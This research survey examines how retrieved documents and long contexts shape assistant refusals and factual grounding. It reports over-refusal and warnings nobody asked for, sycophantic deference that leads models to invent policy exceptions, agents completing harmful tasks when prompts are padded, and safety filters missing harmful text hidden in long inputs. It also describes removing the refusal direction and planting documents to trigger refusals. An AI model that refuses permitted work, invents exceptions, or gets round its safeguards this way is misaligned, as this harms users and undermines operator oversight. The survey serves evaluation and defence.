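A developer can better tell whether the retrieved pages or the surrounding task makes an assistant refuse less often by running the same harmful requests three times: without the search tool, with a tool that always returns an unrelated page, and with normal search. If refusals fall even with the unrelated page, the task is the more likely cause. If they fall only with normal search, the pages are more likely responsible.

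## Documents that cause a model to refuse

Relevant documents can lead a model to refuse harmless questions, as well as to answer harmful ones it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a customer asks the airline's assistant whether a kitchen knife can go in checked baggage, and the retriever returns a page from the security manual about how people hide weapons. That page may accidentally cause the model to refuse. A developer can also cause refusals on purpose, for example by adding a document stating that the assistant cannot change bookings.

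### Harmless questions with harmful passages

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a test of accidental refusals. It has 2,970 prompts, each with one question and three, five or seven passages. The questions cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law and finance, plus a sixth group for other topics.

The harmful questions and answers came from existing collections. A language model then wrote harmless questions in the same fields, with step-by-step answers. The researchers used both sets of answers as passages and arranged them in 15 patterns, from all harmless to all harmful. One prompt contains a question about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain, along with three passages. Two are ordinary medical advice, and the third offers a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

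Every prompt included an instruction to answer using only the documents. A judge model labelled each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which offers something else instead of an answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, directly or indirectly, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Maskey and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to it being a reasoning model, but Qwen1.5-7B is not one, so the difference needs another explanation.

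For Llama, sets of harmless passages had little effect, while putting one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the refusal rate. Extending the same kind of pattern from three passages to seven increased refusals by roughly 20% to 25%. Llama refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medicine and law, and cybersecurity questions were among the least affected. The paper also lists passage order as a cause, but its discussion does not separate order from the number of harmful passages.

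The 53.4% is probably much higher than an ordinary assistant would reach. Twelve of the 15 patterns contain at least one harmful passage, whereas An and colleagues found one in only 5.3% of their Wikipedia sets, even though they searched with harmful questions.

Some of the refusals may also have occurred because the passages lacked the answer. When every passage is harmful, none of them answers the harmless question, so a model that follows the instruction to use only the documents should decline. The judge's instructions treat phrases such as "I cannot provide" as signs of refusal, so the judge may have counted these replies too. Replacing the harmful passages with harmless ones that also lack the answer would show how much of the effect comes from the harmful content.

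### Real texts instead of invented ones

*COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo et al., 2025) gave 13 models English versions of Islamic and Jewish religious texts, which scholars have legitimate reasons to study but which discuss subjects such as warfare. Each set of passages included at least one that a safety judge had flagged. The study did not count replies that the texts lacked the answer as refusals. Refusals still rose with the number of flagged passages, so missing information can't explain the whole effect.

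Refusal rates depended heavily on the task. Among the models that refused often enough to analyse, the average rate for answering questions was 12%, even though one refusal in five attempts was enough to count. For translation and for extracting details such as topics and dates, some combinations of model and prompt had much higher rates, up to 100%. A developer who tests an assistant only with questions could therefore miss most of the refusals.

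In COVER, refusals fell as the total number of passages rose from one to 20, which seems to contradict RagRefuse. But the longer prompts in RagRefuse usually contained more harmful passages, while many of the passages added in COVER were safe. Sullutrone and colleagues also capped the total length, so passages got shorter as more were added. The amount of harmful text and its share of the prompt probably matter more than the number of passages.

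Refusals dropped sharply between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so better training can reduce them. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* that an attacker can still make recent models, including GPT-5.2, refuse harmless questions by planting a document in a collection.

### Adjusting the model's internal state

Maskey and colleagues propose a correction that works without retraining. It starts from a pattern calculated like the refusal direction, but both averages come from harmless questions. The researchers subtract the average for questions that the model refused when it had harmful passages from the average for questions that it answered when it had harmless ones. While the model writes its reply, the software adds some of the resulting pattern, v, at one stage of processing:

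new state = old state + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers tried four strengths at stages in the middle of the model and kept the combination that produced the most direct answers. The refusal rate on harmless questions then fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen.

The researchers report that the method preserves proper refusals, but this is unclear because their results after the correction cover only harmless questions, on which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. They also chose the settings using part of the test set, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions.

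A later experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows why harmful questions need testing too. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) removed the refusal direction, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced mistaken refusals by less. They found that proper refusals produce much the same internal pattern whatever the task, while the pattern for mistaken ones varies between tasks such as translation and answering from documents. An adjustment fitted to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the proper ones. The RagRefuse correction uses only RAG prompts, so it may also preserve more proper refusals than removing the refusal direction does, but a developer would need to check.

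### What an accidental refusal costs

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of rulings, some of which describe violence and sexual abuse in detail. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 5,200 prompts made from 100 disturbing passages in public rulings. GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of requests for a summary. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, but it added a warning to 26.5% of its translations. Qwen3 32B did neither. The researchers consider the warnings a problem because they distract staff and can look like an attempt to influence how staff see a case.

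The refusals were also hard to predict. Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German, and the same request could fail once and succeed the next time. Court staff can translate the passage themselves, but a patient or student who is refused may have no alternative and may conclude that the question was improper.

A one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved Llama's refusals in a sample that deliberately included many requests Llama had handled badly. However, when Sullutrone and colleagues told Llama-3-8B that its texts were historical and religious, refusals did not change significantly.

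Wuhrmann and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.3 70B. This ended the refusals but made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They recommend the method for criminal courts, where trained staff use a model on the court's own computers, but it would be a poor choice for a public assistant.

### Limits written on purpose

An electroencephalography (EEG) device records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. NeuraDock makes one with seven electrodes, all towards the back of the head, and provides an assistant that explains the results. The device cannot measure activity at the front of the head, so the assistant should decline a request to recognise emotions from frontal signals. A general model's training data may cover EEG in depth but not where this device has its electrodes, so NeuraDock puts that information in the prompt.

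Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What the LLM Should Not Say*, tested how well this works with 36 requests. Nine were possible and eight were possible with a caveat. The hardware, the results or the science ruled out another nine, and the software did not yet support the remaining ten. Two models, qwen3.7-max and kimi-k2.6, answered each request once with each of four sets of documents. The fullest set added scientific limits, rules for the assistant and worked cases to the hardware and software documents.

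| Documents in the prompt | Right decision | Impossible requests declined | Possible requests accepted | Met the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 100% | 41.2% | 26.4% |
| Hardware | 70.8% | 100% | 64.7% | 45.8% |
| Hardware and software | 76.4% | 97.4% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Full set | 79.2% | 97.4% | 82.4% | 66.7% |

(The two middle columns are arithmetic from the published results. Xu and colleagues report that wrongful rejections fell from 27.8% to 8.3%, but these are shares of all 72 responses, and only 34 of those concerned possible requests.)

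Without documents, the models declined every impossible request, but they also declined more than half of the possible ones. The documents therefore couldn't improve the rate of correct refusal, and they mainly helped the models accept more requests that the product could fulfill. One question asked whether a user could exclude trials 3 and 8 from an analysis without changing the original file. With no documents or only the hardware profile, Kimi-k2.6 wrongly said no, which was both a refusal and a false statement about the product. It correctly said yes once it had the software documents.

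With the full set of documents, the models made the right decision on every request that was possible without a caveat and every one that the hardware, results or science ruled out. They did badly when the right answer was yes with a caveat. Of 16 responses to such requests, three were right, seven left out the caveat and six refused.

To meet the strict standard, a response had to make the right decision, include at least two thirds of the facts on the researchers' list, and make none of the false claims they had listed in advance. With the full set of documents, 48 responses met it, compared with 49 with the hardware and software documents alone. The difference came entirely from kimi-k2.6. Xu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant examples may have distracted the model, that extra warnings may have made it refuse too much, or that the difference was chance. Too much refusal is an unlikely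 reason, because the full set produced fewer wrongful refusals. The one sign of distraction is that kimi-k2.6, when asked about signals of 12 to 15 Hz, added an irrelevant warning about frequencies above 125 Hz. A difference of one response is too small to show that fewer documents are better, but the extra documents brought no clear gain on this measure.

NeuraDock's own team wrote the documents, the questions and the scoring rules, so the documents may fit the questions unusually well.

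### Several limits at once

The difficulty with "yes, but" also appears in a larger test. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models written policies for 30 invented companies and asked questions that each fell under several policies. For example, one policy may allow a chatbot to describe a product while another forbids personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks about a lunch option, the chatbot should describe the lunch without giving medical advice.

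The models mishandled 33.1% of these requests on average, with rates from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers split the requests into questions about one policy at a time, the five models they tested failed on only 2.4% to 4.2% of them. An error could be giving forbidden information or withholding permitted information, so here too a customer with a legitimate question can be denied an answer.

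Liu and colleagues chose policies that were likely to come up together in one request, but they aimed the questions at particular mistakes, so their error rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. Still, 47.6% of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one policy, and errors were about three times as frequent in those cases. In the main test, the models failed even though the system prompt always contained the relevant limits.

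### Keeping a written limit in place

A developer can at least read a written limit, test it and correct it. For each answer, NeuraDock's software records which documents the model had, along with their version and a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes). If a customer reports a wrongful refusal, the developer can look for the sentence that caused it. An accidental refusal, by contrast, depends on what the retriever returned for that question, and the next update to the document collection may remove the cause or create a new one.

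A written limit also lets the assistant give a more useful reply. It can explain that the device has no electrodes at the front of the head and suggest a measurement the device can make. By contrast, the customer with the kitchen knife might learn only that the assistant won't discuss weapons.

Written limits can become outdated, however. NeuraDock released software with a new type of analysis 12 days after the test. If a document had still listed that analysis as unavailable, the assistant would have turned customers away from a feature that worked.

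The tested assistant put the same documents into every prompt. Xu and colleagues propose retrieving only those relevant to each question, which would shorten the prompt but could omit a limit if the retriever misses it. Developers could avoid this by keeping the limits in every prompt and retrieving only the background material. NeuraDock also restricts the model to selecting from approved analyses and prevents it from running code it writes, so the software will not carry out a nonexistent analysis even if the model wrongly accepts a request for one.

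## When the user or the model sets the documents aside

A limit in the prompt protects users only while the model follows it. Suppose the retriever has put the airline's refund page in the prompt, and the page allows claims up to 30 days after a flight. The model could still answer from its general idea of how airlines handle refunds. It might do this without being told to, because the operator (the company running the assistant) has permitted outside knowledge, or because a customer insists that the page is wrong. The log of retrieved passages would be the same in all three cases.

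### Early experiments on documents and memory

Researchers first tested whether models would set documents aside without being told to, by giving them documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Early tests replaced one name in a passage with another and found that models often still answered from memory. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the swaps were too clumsy. For example, if "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument, which reveals the change.

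They asked eight models questions without documents and had each one write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fresh passage supporting a different answer. The researchers kept only passages that clearly supported their answers, and only questions on which the model gave the same answer again after reading its own background text. In the final test, the model chose between its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain". The researchers measured how often it kept to its memory, leaving out the "uncertain" replies:

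memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + new answers)

On questions about people, places and works, the ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when both passages in the prompt contradicted the original answer. With one passage for each answer, it rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. GPT-4 kept its original answer about half the time even when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones by two to one. These models therefore readily adopted the answer in a coherent document, but did so much less often when another document supported their original answer. Keeping the original answer was not always right, since GPT-4 had answered only about half of the full question set correctly from memory.

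For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, then altered the answer in each document by different amounts. They changed some numbers to a tenth or ten times the true value, and replaced names with anything from names close to the real one to jokes such as "Blob Lawnface" for Bob Green.

| Model | Memory right, followed the wrong document | Document right, kept the wrong memory |
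|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Every model was far more likely to follow a wrong document than to ignore a right one, but the plausibility of the document's answer also mattered. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct document and to 45 mg when an altered document gave that figure, but it kept to 20 mg when the document gave the dose as 3, 12 or 300 mg.

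The models also followed documents less when they were more confident in their own answers. For every 10-point rise in the probability that a model assigned to its answer from memory, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this pattern to choose between the answer from memory and the answer based on the document, by comparing the model's confidence in each relative to its usual range. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected correct documents more often.

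### Current models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models on facts mostly about films, books and other creative works. The "document" was a single sentence stating a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model gave that answer. In the second column, the model had first given its own answer, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source.

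| Model | Sentence before the question | After giving its own answer | Documents-only instruction | Instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

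(The first two columns cover about 450 questions and the last two cover 100. The first figures for Llama and DeepSeek are arithmetic from the published results.)

The rates in the first column are far higher than in *RAG-Stress*, where large models switched to a false answer about 20% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time even for the best-known third of the facts, so the difference can't be mainly because *RAG-Stress* used only facts each model knew. *RAG-Stress* altered one statement in a longer passage, so the surrounding text may have revealed the change, as the Washington Monument did, whereas a bare sentence has no other text to contradict it.

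How well known a fact was mattered more once the model had committed to an answer. Claude then gave up its answer on 95.3% of the most obscure facts and 71.7% of the best known. This is a problem for a company's own rules, because a model is unlikely to have seen them often in training. A model that has departed from the refund page may therefore be equally easy to correct or mislead.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a similar effect of coherence in 31 open models. Every model was more likely to follow a fluent false passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) than a one-line false statement, typically by 19 percentage points. Larger models generally relied more on their memory. But the wording of the question could have a larger effect than coherence or model size. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording shifted reliance on memory by up to 95 points, so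 a single test prompt is a poor guide to how an assistant will treat its documents.

Documents may also have the least influence on the facts developers most need them to supply, such as a refund limit, which can change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute.

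Models sometimes rely on memory even when told to use only the documents. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to use only a given passage, which either agreed with or contradicted what the models had learned. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible and contradicted what it had learned than when the passage agreed. The perfect scores Jeripity Venkata reported under a similar instruction may therefore depend on how short and simple the documents were.

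### When the operator permits outside knowledge

An operator can permit outside knowledge narrowly or broadly. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) lets the model answer from its own knowledge only if the retrieved text does not contain the answer. Under this rule, an airline's assistant could explain what a connecting flight is while still answering refund questions from the airline's refund page.

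A broader permission lets the model overrule documents it considers false. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2,250 questions and altered documents. Telling the model to override documents that conflicted with established facts raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. Nearly all the gain came from documents with a swapped name or a logical contradiction. When the documents contained distracting evidence instead, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 69.2%.

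Without documents, Gemini scored only 44.7%, so even the altered documents helped overall, presumably because much of their text was still true. An assistant that discarded a whole document over one error could do worse than one that kept it.

Allowing a model to rely on its memory doesn't guarantee that it will use that memory well. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly without documents but only 42.0% with misleading ones. Prompts that urged scepticism were not enough to solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly.

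That last figure looks much worse than GPT-5.5's result under Jeripity Venkata's instruction, which also warned that the document might contain errors. But the two tests used different models and different documents. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from questions with more than one accepted answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata picked wrong names at random from the same category.

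Broad permission would be risky for the airline, because a model that expects a longer refund limit might treat a correct page as a mistake.

### When a customer disputes the refund policy

Suppose a customer who flew 45 days ago asks for a refund, and the model replies that the page allows only 30 days. The customer objects that the page is out of date and the limit is 90 days. The model can't check this.

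The model would be most useful if it repeated the information on the page and passed the dispute to an employee. If it declined to answer, it would withhold information it has. It might describe what airlines usually allow if it answered from memory. The worst response would be to agree to 90 days and invent an exception to justify it. Air Canada had to pay for a similar statement by its chatbot.

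Operators can instruct a model in writing not to invent exceptions. The customer-service prompt in *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of online retail, tells the model to use only the policy text and to state no period, condition or cost that is not in it. Other instructions may have the opposite effect. In *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests agents on ambiguous retail policies, all four models denied requests significantly less often when instructed to be very helpful than when instructed to be direct.

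*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on users who dispute a supplied text. The researchers gave 19 small and medium open models 770 claims from US government climate assessments. The models had to choose the confidence rating each claim had received in its assessment, from low to very high. The user either applied no pressure, stated a wrong rating as a belief, challenged the right rating or cited experts who disagreed with it.

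The researchers also varied how much text they supplied, starting with the claim alone, then adding the evidence for it, the gaps in the research, and finally the authors' explanation of their confidence, which normally includes the rating itself. The table shows how often four models chose the right rating when the user cited experts.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Confidence explained |
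|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

User pressure sharply reduced accuracy when the models had only the claim. Mistral scored 52.9% without pressure and 4.3% with it. Providing the full text restored much of the accuracy, but the models still chose the wrong rating about half the time, even though the text usually contained the right one. They would have made some of these errors without pressure. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Under pressure and with only the claim, Gemma's versions with 1 and 4 billion parameters scored 0%, while the 270-million version scored 54.2%, the same as without pressure.

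Llama and Gemma did worse with partial evidence than with none. Koneru and colleagues suggest that isolated statements of uncertainty make it easier to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. A refund page that mentions exceptions without explaining when they apply might have the same weakness.

Larger commercial models give a customer's word less weight than a credible source's. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) had the user and a source each support a different wrong answer. When GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models changed their answer, they mostly chose the source's. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" caused more errors than having the user claim expertise. This should favor the refund page over a customer's claim, but a customer can also gain influence by citing a source.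 In Shapira and colleagues' test, a user who reported the result of a lookup tool swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did.

The customer's figure of 90 days may sway the model more than the objection does. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, for short factual answers, models give way almost entirely because the user names a wrong answer. Small models vary in how often they give way to an objection that names no alternative. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the rate was 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B, 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither study supplied documents, so a refund page in the prompt could lower these rates.

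A developer can't solve the problem just by choosing the model that defers to users least. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from a reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct. Prompts that discouraged deference to users also made models less likely to accept good corrections.

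Deferring to users and accepting corrections from credible sources depend partly on the same weights, the learned numbers inside a model. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in Llama-3.1-8B and set them to zero. The model then deferred to users less often, but it also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Its general abilities stayed close to normal.

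These experiments show little about what a model does after giving way. Koneru and colleagues required models to answer with a letter, and Shapira and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the models could not explain themselves or decline. Jeripity Venkata let models answer freely, and four of the five almost always kept their answer or adopted the new one. DeepSeek did neither in 25.5% of cases, which included hedging and refusals. None of these tests measured how often a model invented support for its new position, the most expensive outcome for the airline.

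### Harmful questions

None of these studies had a user dismiss the documents and then ask a harmful question. The nearest evidence on operators comes from the Bloomberg test with mostly relevant passages, where letting the model use outside knowledge barely changed the rate of harmful answers.

In the Ottawa experiment, Gemma-3-12B answered far fewer harmful questions correctly with unrelated articles than with no documents. A user who persuaded such a model to disregard the articles might undo that protection. Disregarding relevant articles could instead reduce harmful answers, since relevant articles sometimes make them more common. But a disregarded article stays in the prompt, and Qwen answered from memory when given on-topic articles even though nobody had told it to disregard them.

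The factual experiments don't show whether pressure would also make a model answer a harmful question, because revising a fact, such as a date, is different from dropping a refusal. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deference on facts shares a mechanism with excessive praise or validation of a user's moral views, and those behaviors seem closer to factual deference than safety refusals do. How firmly a model sticks to a refund page may therefore not predict whether it will refuse to help with a crime.

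## Refusals when the context is very long

A model's safety might depend on the length of a prompt as well as its content. Suppose the airline gives its assistant the whole policy library and a year of customer emails, so that a harmful request arrives with more text than a long novel. If the model became less safe, the cause could be the length itself or the additional relevant material that a longer prompt might contain.

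Developers measure length in tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and 100 tokens of English are roughly 75 words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and some models now have windows of a million tokens or more.

In the Ottawa experiment, answers were safest when the documents were unrelated articles, but no document exceeded about 36,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 tokens. Other researchers have tested prompts of 200,000 tokens, and a few have tested prompts of nearly a million. The Ottawa results can't show what happens at those lengths.

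### Padding an agent's task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding around each task without changing the task itself. They used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, in categories such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless ones. Each task came with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that agents would rarely fail for lack of skill. The tools were simulated, and the researchers used a checklist to score how much of the task the agent completed.

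The researchers used four kinds of padding: random tokens, passages of fiction, reference text on the task's general subject, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high, with no decline up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |
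| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points at the longest padding |

(The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results section describes the rate as halving.)

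A longer context can therefore make refusals more or less frequent. The two models with the largest context windows also lost much of their ability well before those windows were full. Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at most a twentieth of its stated limit.

### Unwilling or no longer able

As the context grew, Grok 4 Fast became less likely to refuse harmful tasks but also much less able to carry them out. At 200,000 tokens, it could not complete the harmless tasks either. This gives developers little reassurance, because a later model that handles long prompts better might keep the low refusal rate and be able to carry out the harmful tasks.

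GPT-4.1-nano shows the opposite pattern. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its starting level, which could look like growing caution. But its success on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. A rough calculation combines the two:

0.5 × (60 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.32

Together, the loss of ability and the additional refusals are enough to explain the fall, and the loss of ability contributed more. Hadeliya and colleagues also doubt that safety training caused all the new refusals. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than it did with 200,000, while its ability declined further.

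A high refusal rate in a long prompt is poor evidence that a model has recognised harm, because models can also decline harmless questions more often as the prompt grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave models a reference book about invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, then asked questions containing a false detail, such as the wrong width for a star. The right response was to correct the detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions when the text was about 2,000 tokens long, but 89.6% when it was 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15.4% to 78.8% at 512,000 tokens, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 0.4% to 25.0%.

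The models in this test never made up a fact that the book left out, in 5,760 attempts. But *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that most invented more answers about things not in the documents at the longer length. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 41.7% to 53.9%. Missing-information refusals, which protected users in the shorter tests, may become more or less common as the documents grow, depending on the model.

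Agents can also refuse too late. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came after the agent had used at least one tool, and that this share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that looks up a victim's details and then declines to write a threatening message has already done part of the harm.

The type of padding mattered less consistently. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful work with fiction, followed by relevant text, random tokens and other tasks. Unlike in the earlier tests of relevant pages, relevant text did not make it more harmful than fiction did, but the researchers chose text that matched only the general category and avoided anything that might help with the task. Padding also did more damage when it came after the task than before it, possibly because it put a long gap between the instructions and the work.

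These results come from four models and mostly from random tokens, which no real assistant would retrieve. GPT-4.1-nano judged its own refusals and those of every other model except GPT-5. Some of the services the researchers used to access the models may also have added their own filters.

### Questions about long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used material closer to what people give an assistant. Workers collected web documents on sensitive subjects and wrote a harmful instruction for each. For a document about how Americans perceive fake news, the instruction asked for a false message about share prices. The benchmark has 1,543 cases. Its documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,000 tokens, so the test is closer in length to the Ottawa experiment than to the padded tasks.

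All 16 models, which date from 2024 or earlier, were less safe with the document than with the instruction alone. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Safe, instruction only | Safe, with document | Incidental protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | −12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | −17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | −25.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | −33.3 |
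| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | −57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | −60.8 |

The scoring exaggerates the drop. With the document, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before it and once after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Without the document, each model answered only once. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had needed two safe answers without the document, and the two had been independent, its rate would have been about 81% (0.899 × 0.899), so the scoring could account for most of its drop. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 55%, still far above its 13.4% with the document.

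Lu and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of content from that of length. In the first test, they gave four models 400 instructions with either no context or one of three equally long texts: random words, an irrelevant document or the relevant document. All four models were least safe with the relevant document. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were much less safe with it than with the other two texts, while the type of text made little difference for the two Llama 3.1 models.

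In the second test, the researchers took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and shortened them to various lengths, always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and barely changed after that, similar to how a single document was enough to lower refusals in Yu and colleagues' search agents. The Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew, even though the added paragraphs were less and less relevant. Length itself therefore appears to affect some models, while others respond mainly to relevance.

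The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the Ottawa one, in which unrelated articles made Llama-3.1-8B safer. The difference could come from the longer text or from the Ottawa instruction to answer only from the articles.

The kind of task also mattered here. With the document, models on average gave safe answers to 46.3% of plain questions but to fewer than 30% of requests to write, summarise, rewrite or brainstorm. This fits the explanation that Bloomberg's safe passages did more harm partly because many of its prompts asked for a piece of writing.

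Adding the stronger of two safety prompts raised GPT-4o's safety rate with documents from 40.4% to 95.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13.4% to 84.4%. A prompt this effective could also make a model refuse harmless questions, so a developer would need to test those too.

Safety training may need long examples too. A separate project also called *LongSafety* (2024) found that combining safety training on short prompts with ordinary training on long ones did not make models safe in long contexts. This fits An and colleagues' suspicion that safety training carries over poorly to prompts full of documents.

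### Newer models

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, most of them released in 2025. In the simplest version, they inserted a plainly harmful request at a random point in text from old books and asked the model to describe the procedure in the inserted facts. On average, 100% of responses were safe with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000.

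GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 96%, so models from the same family can differ widely. All the models were much less safe when they had to piece the request together from fragments.

A model might also give a safe response in this test because it failed to find the harmful request. The researchers counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request, so incomplete answers counted as safe. To check whether GPT-OSS-20B was missing requests, they hid harmless ones in the same way. It handled 95% of them correctly with no book text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens, while its safety rate stayed at 99%. Some of its safe responses may therefore have come from missing the harmful request.

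The test also stops at 64,000 tokens, well short of the point where the padded agents failed. *ATLAS* (2026) measured the general abilities of 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens and then diverged sharply, so safety results at 64,000 tokens may be a poor guide to how models behave at a million.

### Filters that lose the harmful part

The filters that companies place around a model can also fail when the text is long. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 filters, counting strict and loose settings separately, on short harmful texts hidden among harmless Wikipedia passages. The total length varied from about 250 to 32,000 words. The share of harmful texts that the filters caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average, while their accuracy on harmless texts barely changed.

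| Filter | Harmful texts caught, about 250 words | About 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 0.0% |

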